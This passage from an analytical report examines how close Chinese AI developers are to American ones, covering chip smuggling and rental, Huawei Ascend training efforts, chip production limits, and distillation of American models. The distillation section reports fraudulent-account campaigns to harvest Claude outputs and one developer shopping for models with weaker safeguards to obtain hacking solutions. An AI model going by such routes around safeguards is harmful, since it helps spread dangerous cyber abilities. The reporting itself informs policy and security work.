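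Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia, costing more than $2.5 billion. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, together they would provide a fifth as much computing power as all the chips China has legally bought from abroad. Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs another cluster in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours.

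ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This objection seems weak, since chips have to exchange data quickly with other chips in the same cluster, but the engineers can be far away. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle for some companies.

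### Denied chips and chips never effectively denied

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 and K2.5, on the H800, a chip that the United States at first allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Moonshot released K2.5 more than two years after it became illegal to export the H800 to China, which shows that a ban on sales takes a long time to affect companies that already have the chips.

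V4, K3, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash probably belong with them, although for a different reason. The United States officially denied Blackwell chips to China, but the developers of these models apparently got enough of them for training. These developers are several months behind with some access to Blackwell, so their lag doesn't show how far behind they would be without it.

It is harder to tell how the developers in the Hopper group got their chips. Alibaba and Z.ai could have used H800s bought when Nvidia could legally sell them to China, but their models' weights would look the same if they had used H100s, which the United States never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, or had rented chips abroad. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on Hopper chips, the model matched V4 Pro in UK AISI's cyber tests without Blackwell chips. This is plausible because enough older chips can replace newer ones. V4 Pro's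 estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells have about the computing power of 5,000 to 6,300 H800s, or roughly 5% of the H800s that China legally bought. Keeping Blackwells out of China completely would have made V4 Pro slower or more expensive to train, but probably not impossible.

Of the models in the table, only LongCat-2.0 might show what a Chinese developer could do without Nvidia's data-centre chips, and only if Meituan's account of its training is accurate.

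## Can chips made in China train a frontier model?

No developer has publicly shown that it trained a frontier model on Chinese chips. Meituan has come closest with LongCat-2.0, which is as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The company says it trained the model without Nvidia hardware. Most other work on Chinese chips has involved running finished models (inference) or refining them (post-training). Inference is the easier of the two, and both are easier than training a model from scratch (pre-training).

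### Why pre-training is so hard

For inference, an operator needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model. Each copy runs independently, so if a chip fails, the operator can send requests to another copy. Post-training changes the model's parameters, so it needs several times as much memory as inference and constant communication between chips, but it is usually shorter than pre-training. It took less than 1% of V3's training chip-hours, though developers now use much more computing for it.

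In pre-training, thousands of chips work through every step together for weeks or months, and none can begin the next step until the slowest has finished. A single failure can stop them all. If each chip fails on average once every m days, a cluster of N chips stops about once every

m / N days.

Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or one per chip about every 2,100 days. At that rate, a cluster of 2,048 chips would stop about once a day and a cluster of 50,000 about once an hour. After each stop, training resumes from the last saved copy of the model, and the developer loses the work done since. A developer with weaker chips needs more of them and will have more interruptions even if each chip is just as reliable.

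A chip can also return a wrong number without stopping the training run, and the error can spread through the model before anyone notices. Engineers have spent well over a decade writing and correcting programs for Nvidia's chips, but Huawei's software is newer and has fewer users. As a result, engineers using Huawei's chips often have to write new routines when they change a model's design.

These problems affect every alternative to Nvidia. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel chips. When the team increased the number of processors from 384 to 12,288, training ran at about 90% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. But the team trained its largest model on only 100 billion tokens, less than a three-hundredth of what Meituan reports for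 LongCat-2.0. The run shows that many unfamiliar chips can work together quickly, which is easier than keeping them working for months.

### Running and refining DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is the best-supported claim about Chinese hardware, because anyone with Ascend servers can download the model and try it. He Hui, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, told The Straits Times that V4 shows leading Chinese models can now run on Chinese hardware.

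Huawei went further and said that V4 was partly trained on its chips. It did not say how much of the training used them, so the statement is compatible with the traces of training on Blackwell chips in V4's weights.

Post-training on Ascend is better documented. In June 2026, a team from Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen announced that it had post-trained V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating all 1.6 trillion parameters. Feng's report of the announcement, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026), relied on a social media post by the Shenzhen government. A month later, one of the institutions, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, published technical details in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026).

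With the institute's initial, publicly available set-up, the chips reached only 11.67% of their theoretical speed. Communication took 52% of the time. Almost half of that communication time was spent combining partial results from different chips, and over a third was spent passing data from one group of layers to the next. Traffic between the model's experts, DeepSeek's main worry with the H800, took less than 15%, which the institute attributes to the fast links inside Huawei's 384-chip system.

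V4's attention method also caused delays. It took up about a quarter of the computation time, but the chips' arithmetic units were mostly idle while they waited for the scattered pieces of data the method selects. The institute divided the model differently among the chips and rewrote the slowest routines, partly with an AI agent. These changes raised the speed to 34.22% of the chips' theoretical maximum, close to the roughly 35% DeepSeek got from H800s when training V3.

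This was a much smaller job than the post-training that turns a base model into a general assistant. The institute took DeepSeek's finished model and specialised it in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, using about 10,000 worked examples in the final stage. V4 Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The team, which included a chip seller, reported these results itself.

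### Earlier claims of pre-training on Ascend

Chinese developers have claimed since at least 2024 to pre-train models on domestic chips. The speech-technology company iFlytek and the state-owned operator China Telecom both made this claim about their language models that year. In January 2026, Z.ai said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips. None of these models was near the frontier in general capability.

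*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model has 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, and Huawei judged it comparable to DeepSeek-R1. Before training it, Huawei's engineers simulated about 10,000 designs to find one that suited the hardware. Ascend chips calculate quickly relative to how fast they move data, so a model with fewer but wider layers ran faster. This and other changes raised the chips' speed from 18.9% to 30% of the theoretical maximum.

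At that speed, the cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. It would have needed 117 days to process the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3. DeepSeek processed them in 54 days with a third as many chips. Huawei had an incentive to make its chips look good, so these figures are unlikely to understate their performance.

A dispute over another Pangu model shows why outside checks matter. Huawei said it had trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch on its Ascend chips. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived the model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied this, and nobody has settled the dispute in public.

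DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend to train R1's successor. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run and went back to Nvidia chips for training, keeping Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed instability, slow links between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek has not confirmed the story, but it fits the technical difficulties that Huawei's engineers describe.

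### LongCat-2.0

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, noted that it matched DeepSeek's latest flagship in number of parameters and the length of text it could handle. Meituan reported in its model description, *LongCat-2.0*, that it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens using "AI ASIC superpods" (clusters of purpose-built AI chips) and never had to return to an earlier version because of a failed stretch of training.

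Meituan does not name the chips' maker. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* (xyzlabs) says outsiders identified them as Huawei Ascend 910Cs from details such as memory size, without confirmation from Meituan or Huawei. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), which describes a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, contains another clue that they are Huawei's. It says Meituan changed how the system handled errors in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips.

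According to the same article, Meituan cut the cluster's daily failure rate by more than 70%, wrote routines that give exactly the same answer every time, and compared results bit by bit to catch silent errors. The article doesn't give the original failure rate. For an earlier model, Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) reported that training ran 98.48% of the time over 30 days, a loss of about 11 hours. A comparable uptime figure for LongCat-2.0 would be better evidence of stability.

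Meituan's numbers do at least fit together. It says that the cluster processed over a trillion tokens a day, so 35 trillion would take about 35 days. Fifty thousand chips over 35 days make 1.75 million chip-days, roughly in line with the "millions of accelerator-days" in the model's description. With about 48 billion active parameters per token, training took

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations,

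almost the same as V4 Pro. The reported speeds also allow a comparison of how much useful work each chip did in three training runs.

| Model | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Useful operations per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 1,550 | 343 trillion |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascends | 243 | 57 trillion |
| LongCat-2.0 | About 50,000, maker unnamed | 231 | 67 trillion |

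Both developers using Chinese chips got about a fifth or a sixth as much computation from each chip as DeepSeek got from an H800. These figures are rough because they come from rounded numbers and leave out attention computation, but these errors are too small to close the gap. If Meituan used 910Cs, which can perform about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, it got only 8% of their theoretical speed. A 910C consists of two processors in one package, so the figure would be about 17% if Meituan counted each processor as a chip. Only part of the cluster may also have been training the model at any one time.

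LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, compared with 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. It scored 88.9% on graduate-level science questions, below both Claude models. Opus 4.6 was almost five months old when LongCat-2.0 was released. Meituan chose the tests and measured LongCat-2.0's scores itself, so the true lag is probably longer.

The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that outsiders couldn't download the model at launch, which made it hard to verify. Meituan has since published the weights, so others can now test the model's abilities. They still can't confirm which chips trained it, because the lack of an Nvidia trace in the weights is only weak evidence. Meituan's claim that it trained the model without Nvidia chips is probably true, because it is specific and consistent, and because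 a company is unlikely to invent a low speed per chip.

Even if the claim is true, it would not prove that China can make such a cluster alone. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, but in 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the processors through intermediaries before TSMC stopped the orders. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had received about 2.9 million of them, and a cluster of 50,000 910Cs would use 100,000. The chips used to train LongCat-2.0 might therefore contain parts made in Taiwan and South Korea.

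### DeepSeek's plan for V5

DeepSeek now plans to try again. In September 2026, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that founder Liang Wenfeng had told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority. Two people said he expected Huawei to deliver training chips as early as the fourth quarter. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*, Liang called the plan one of DeepSeek's biggest strategic bets and expected Huawei's chips to catch up with Nvidia's within a few years.

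On 3 November, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily cited several unnamed people in the industry as saying that DeepSeek would train its next generation, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds that the new Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware. These are plans, and none of the reports says that training has begun. Liang was also speaking to potential investors.

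DeepSeek is also training a model with 2 trillion parameters and plans one with 8 trillion. The Standard cites a mainland media estimate that training the smaller model requires 15,000 B200s, 30,000 H100s, 30,000 Ascend 950s or 60,000 Ascend 910Cs. The estimate doesn't give a training time, so the chip counts alone mean little. If 3% of the parameters are active, as in V4 Pro, 30,000 H100s could finish in about three weeks, and 10,000 would take about nine. The estimate also treats an Ascend 950 as equal to an H100, which seems to overrate the Ascend.

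### One Ascend chip against one Nvidia chip

Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions. The 950PR is for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's text, and the 950DT is for training and generating answers. The table compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. The Ascend figures for memory and links come from *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), and the figure for arithmetic speed comes from Huawei's September 2025 announcement. All the figures in the table are the makers' specifications, which real training never reaches.

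| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | About 1,000 trillion | About 4,500 trillion |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4,000 GB a second | 8,000 GB a second |
| Links to other chips | 2,000 GB a second | 1,800 GB a second |

Nvidia's B300 is about four and a half times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 8-bit arithmetic and has twice the memory and twice the memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, is about twice as fast as the 950DT. Huawei is good at linking chips together, so it makes up for weak chips by connecting very many of them. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs outperformed Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwells by about 70% but used almost four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so it is limited more by the number of chips.

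### What limits production

The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which China can't buy. These machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older machines in Chinese factories use 193-nanometre light. SMIC, China's main manufacturer of advanced chips, can still make fine patterns with the older machines by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra exposure takes time and adds chances for error, and the resulting chips are still at least a generation behind those TSMC makes for Nvidia.

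Errors matter more for large chips. If defects fall at random with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that have none is

yield = e^(−A × D).

An Ascend processor of the 910 family has an area of about 6.7 square centimetres. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of those being made for Huawei were usable, up from 20% a year earlier. A yield of 40% implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 63% of chips half the size would work. Nvidia's processors are larger than Huawei's, so a factory like SMIC's would waste even more silicon making them.

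High-bandwidth memory may be scarcer than processors. Chinese companies stockpiled Korean memory before the American controls of December 2024, and chip production now depends increasingly on Chinese memory suppliers. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, might produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for about 250,000 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

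Huawei has responded by designing its own memory for the 950 series. The version in the 950PR transfers 1,600 gigabytes a second, about half as much as an H100's memory, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend*. The faster memory in the 950DT is the more important test, and someone must also manufacture it in large numbers.

### A year's output in the two supply chains

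Estimates of China's AI chip output in 2026 differ by a factor of two or three. The low estimate, about 250,000 H100-equivalents, is implied by the Institute for Progress's comparison of Chinese output with a million H200s. The high estimate comes from Bloomberg, which reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend processors in 2026. Each 910C uses two of these processors, so that is enough for 800,000 910Cs, or about 640,000 H100-equivalents. This higher figure is a target that the memory shortage makes doubtful, but it also excludes smaller Chinese chip designers such as Cambricon.

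Nvidia's output is far larger. In October 2025, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors and expected the total, including the next generation, to reach 20 million by the end of 2026. He counted each chip's two processors separately, so the remaining 14 million processors equal 7 million chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, spread over five quarters, that is about 14 million H100-equivalents a year. Chinese output would be 2% to 5% of this, and a smaller share if you include Google's and Amazon's chips in the total. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

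Such small shares still allow some large training runs. LongCat-2.0's cluster would be about 6% of a year's production if Huawei met its target. The largest runs need far more chips. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, or fifty times as many as LongCat-2.0 required. Matching that in 100 days at Meituan's speed per chip would take about 860,000 chips, more than a year of Huawei's planned output. About 210,000 would be enough if Chinese engineers could get 34% of a 910C's theoretical speed throughout training, as the Shenzhen team did in post-training.

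Chinese chips could probably train a model near the frontier if the developer used efficient methods, as DeepSeek did with Nvidia's H800s. A developer that relied on more computing power instead would need a large part of China's chip supply, leaving fewer chips for experiments and users. The answer also depends on the date, because both the frontier and Huawei's chips keep improving.

### Did exclusion speed up China's chip industry?

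Critics argue that the controls created the industry they were meant to hold back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument in April 2026, before V4 came out. The Straits Times reported him saying that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Huang had a financial interest, since Nvidia had lost billions of dollars in Chinese sales, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

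Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy domestic chips, which were slower and had worse software. Their orders for Nvidia's H20 chips in early 2025 were worth more than the roughly $12 billion Huawei reportedly expected to earn from AI chips in all of 2026. When Washington stopped H20 sales, some of that demand went to Huawei.

Beijing then reinforced the effect. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology firms to stop ordering one of Nvidia's workstation cards. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Some local governments also cut electricity prices for data centres that used these chips. A chipmaker with guaranteed buyers can afford to build factories before its products are competitive. Despite these measures,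 Chinese companies have continued to order Nvidia's graphics cards by the million.

Public funding has also grown. In 2024, the third round of China's national semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds together.

But China wanted to make its own chips long before October 2022. The government set up the national fund in 2014. A year later, its industrial plan Made in China 2025 called for the country to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025. Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018. The October 2022 controls can't have caused these decisions. But some of the investment between 2018 and 2022 may have been a response to earlier American pressure, since Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for a time in 2018 and began restricting Huawei in 2019.

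The early plans also fell well short of the official target, which was for factories in China to supply 40% of the country's chips in 2020. The research firm IC Insights estimated that they supplied only about 16%. This supports the critics, because it suggests that subsidies without committed customers had not been enough. But it doesn't show how much faster the industry grew after 2022 than it would have anyway.

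Restrictions on finished AI chips give Huawei customers, but restrictions on chipmaking machines, memory and orders at TSMC limit what it can sell them. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an extra customer doesn't increase this year's output, although the customer's money may pay for more capacity later. An exporter that wanted to avoid helping Huawei could in principle sell China finished chips while withholding the machines, which is roughly what Washington attempted with the H20 and H200. The critics' argument therefore applies mainly to restricting chips, and much less to restricting machines.

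Exclusion has probably helped Huawei most with software, because writing it doesn't require lithography machines. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled the speed of V4 Pro's post-training on the same hardware, and Meituan had to learn how to keep tens of thousands of unfamiliar chips running. Engineers with unlimited access to Nvidia chips would have had much less reason to do this work. Resuming American sales would not fully reverse this effect, because what these teams learned would remain useful.

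## How much of the closeness comes from copying American models?

Copying American models probably explains a substantial part of how close Chinese developers are to American ones, but nobody has measured how much. The best-known estimate is about half. There is much better public evidence on how much Chinese developers collected from American models than on how much it improved their own.

### What a developer copies, and why it saves compute

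In distillation, a developer gives questions or tasks to a stronger model (the teacher), records the output and trains its own model (the student) on it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used the word more narrowly in a 2015 paper, where they trained a student to match the probabilities a teacher gave to every possible answer. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because its developer doesn't reveal the probabilities. They get only text, so distillation today mostly means using another model to produce training data.

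*Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) describes four uses of a teacher model. It can write new tasks and answers, write out the reasoning that leads to an answer, clean up existing data, or grade the student model's own attempts. The graded attempts go into reinforcement learning, and the other material goes into pre-training or supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates good solutions. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning because it is especially valuable.

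Imitation saves compute because reinforcement learning is wasteful at first. As an illustration, a model that solves a type of problem once in 500 attempts must write about 500 solutions to get one worth learning from. A stronger model that succeeds half the time needs about two, and it runs on someone else's chips. Once the first model has imitated enough of these solutions to succeed once in five attempts, its own reinforcement learning becomes far more productive. American developers now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

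DeepSeek used its own R1 as the teacher for Qwen models of different sizes, and the results show both the power of the method and one of its limits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares how the students did.

| Model | Active parameters | School mathematics competition | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
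| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1, but the smaller ones learned much less, so a developer still needs a strong base model of its own. It also needs to do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that producing the student's attempts takes most of the compute at this stage, and that another model's attempts can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a practitioner at the AI company Zyphra, similarly describes distilled data as mostly a starting point and attributes the real leaps in capability to the reinforcement learning that follows.

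### The accusations

Around the time of R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' hidden reasoning. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, as Just Security reports.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The three campaigns focused on reasoning, programming and tool use.

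In a memo on 23 April, White House science policy director Kratsios also accused foreign entities, principally based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. ASIS International reports that he said the resulting products could appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, which is a weaker claim than saying they equal the originals. He did not object to distillation in general, and LawAI quotes him calling its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models.

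In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American security agencies said that six Chinese companies had been mining American models since 2024. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) lists the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers than before.

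| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
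| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, which the press rounds to nearly 200 million. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and accused MiniMax of setting up a service that resold access to American models to collect such records.

These totals overstate the amount of new training material. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. At least some of those exchanges became training data, but they also saved the companies the cost of answering. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already collected.

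Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. At the same rate, the September total would be 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens, compared with the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. But Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of the exchanges, so the other developers got far fewer tokens.

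There is little public evidence of copying from Claude in V4. DeepSeek released the model in April, so the 12.1 million exchanges of July came too late. The 150,000 reported in February were too few to matter much, and Lambert expected their effect on V4 to be negligible. A Council on Foreign Relations assessment of V4 attributes all 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's share was below 1%. DeepSeek may have collected much more from OpenAI, or from Anthropic without being noticed, but V4's closeness to the frontier doesn't prove what distillation from Claude achieves.

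### The denials, and how far to believe each side

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This doesn't rule out distillation, because a better architecture lets a model learn more from the same data, including data from Claude.

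In 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pre-training for R1's base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained such text. Pages like these could also lead a Chinese model to introduce itself as ChatGPT or Claude, as some do, so these introductions prove little about deliberate copying.

In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the accusations as a way for Washington to unite its companies, Congress and the administration behind one agenda.

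Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these developers and campaigns for export controls. Outsiders can't inspect its logs, but it says it identified the companies through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. Other evidence makes large-scale copying likely even without those logs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that Chinese companies and universities routinely use American models to prepare training data for domestic ones. CNAS cites a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. None of this evidence shows how much copying improved the Chinese models.

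### The estimate that copying closes half the gap

The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes roughly half of the gap between American and Chinese models, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours also reports that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. From that difference alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, but the measured lag is about six and a half months.

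These figures fit together if the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio R:

lag = c × ln R.

If a ratio of 16 produces a lag of 13 months, c is about 4.7 months, and a lag of 6.5 months corresponds to a ratio of 4. Chinese developers are performing as if the Americans had 4 times their compute instead of 16, so the help they get from elsewhere has the same effect as quadrupling their compute. This is a reconstruction from the published figures, and the institute's own model may be more elaborate. But "half the gap" and "four times the chips" are probably the same result expressed in two ways, so one doesn't confirm the other.

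On this reading, the estimate is the expected lag minus the measured one, so it includes anything else that helps Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives almost the same numbers, six to seven months now and 13 to 14 without help, but attributes the difference to following closely behind in general, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind somebody else. Besides distillation, drafting includes adopting methods that American companies have already proved, training on the same specialised data, reading published research and stealing secrets. If these other kinds of help matter, distillation alone closes less than half the gap. The estimate could also understate the total help if Chinese developers have handicaps besides their lack of compute, such as worse software, because they would then be more than 13 months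 behind without it.

The result also depends on the inputs. With the same value of c, a compute ratio of 10 gives an expected lag of about 11 months, which leaves only four months to explain, while a ratio of 30 gives 16 months and leaves more than nine. If the measured lag is eight months, as CAISI found for V4 Pro, a ratio of 16 leaves five months to explain.

Epoch AI instead looked at how much compute distillation has saved in known cases. Learning from R1 cut the pre-training compute Qwen models needed several-fold on the science test and by far more in mathematics. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, though distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. A factor of four is within that range, although Epoch AI calls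 the evidence patchy. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate is close to the institute's, but may draw on similar reasoning.

Lambert is more sceptical. He doesn't consider distillation crucial to Chinese post-training and doubts that anyone can easily express its effect in months. Measuring that effect directly would mean training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data. CNAS notes that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have.

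A coalition could know how much distillation contributes today and still not know how much China would lose without it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that Chinese experts could write equally good training data, and that developers copy from models mainly because it is cheaper and easier. But CNAS regards the small size of China's industry for expert-written data as a sign of dependence on American models. Both could be right, in which case cutting off access would hurt China most in the first year or so.

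### What Kimi K3's weakness in hacking suggests

If Chinese developers rely on copying American models, their own models should be weak wherever the American ones refuse to answer. The Decoder suggests that this explains why Kimi K3 scores well on general benchmarks but could not complete any exploits in the joint British and American test. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so data collected from Claude would contain few good examples. The American models ran without their safeguards in the test, so they showed abilities that another developer could hardly have copied.

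Anthropic's account of Z.ai fits this explanation. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect solutions to hacking challenges from Claude Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. It then turned to another American company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

But Anthropic also says that in its experiments, students gained dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when the copied exchanges contained little about either, because they picked up the teacher's general reasoning. If this effect is strong, a lack of hacking examples doesn't explain K3's result well.

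Another possible explanation is that Moonshot didn't try to make K3 good at hacking, since none of the 35 benchmarks it published for the model covered the subject. CNAS makes the same point about Chinese models in general. They score well in science and software but poorly on abstract puzzles, which could result from copying or from a decision to put scarce resources into commercially useful skills.

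Building an exploit also takes many steps, all of which have to work. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes the task 60% of the time. At 70% per step, it completes the task 3% of the time. A moderate difference in general reliability could therefore look like a complete lack of skill. If reliability over many steps comes from long reinforcement learning, a chip shortage might explain K3's result.

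In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve K3, which goes beyond what the test results show. Fable became Anthropic's flagship only in June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last weeks of K3's training. Anthropic's September report says that nearly all the customer requests Moonshot passed on in one ten-day period went to Opus, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes was by Z.ai. Kratsios may have had other information, but the public evidence for copying from Claude in general is stronger than the evidence for copying from Fable.

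### Following and leading

A developer that distills another's model has to wait for its release, and then needs time to collect its answers and train on them. Distillation also can't copy an ability that no accessible model has. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Hindustan Times suggests that Chinese developers may at times improve faster than American ones but never overtake them.

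Some Chinese executives share this view. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese media account in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to truly surpass Claude. (The Information gave another reason for the ban, that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.)

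This limit applies only when a developer relies on copying alone. A student model can pass its teacher if its developer adds good data and training of its own. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, and believes this was largely because the company had distilled it well from Opus. Epoch AI also notes that catching up makes it easier to overtake later, because a developer's own discoveries then start from a higher level. A Chinese developer could therefore use copying to get close and its own research to get ahead, if it had enough compute for that research. None had gotten ahead by the end of 2025, which is consistent with dependence on copying, but a shortage of chips would lead to the same result.

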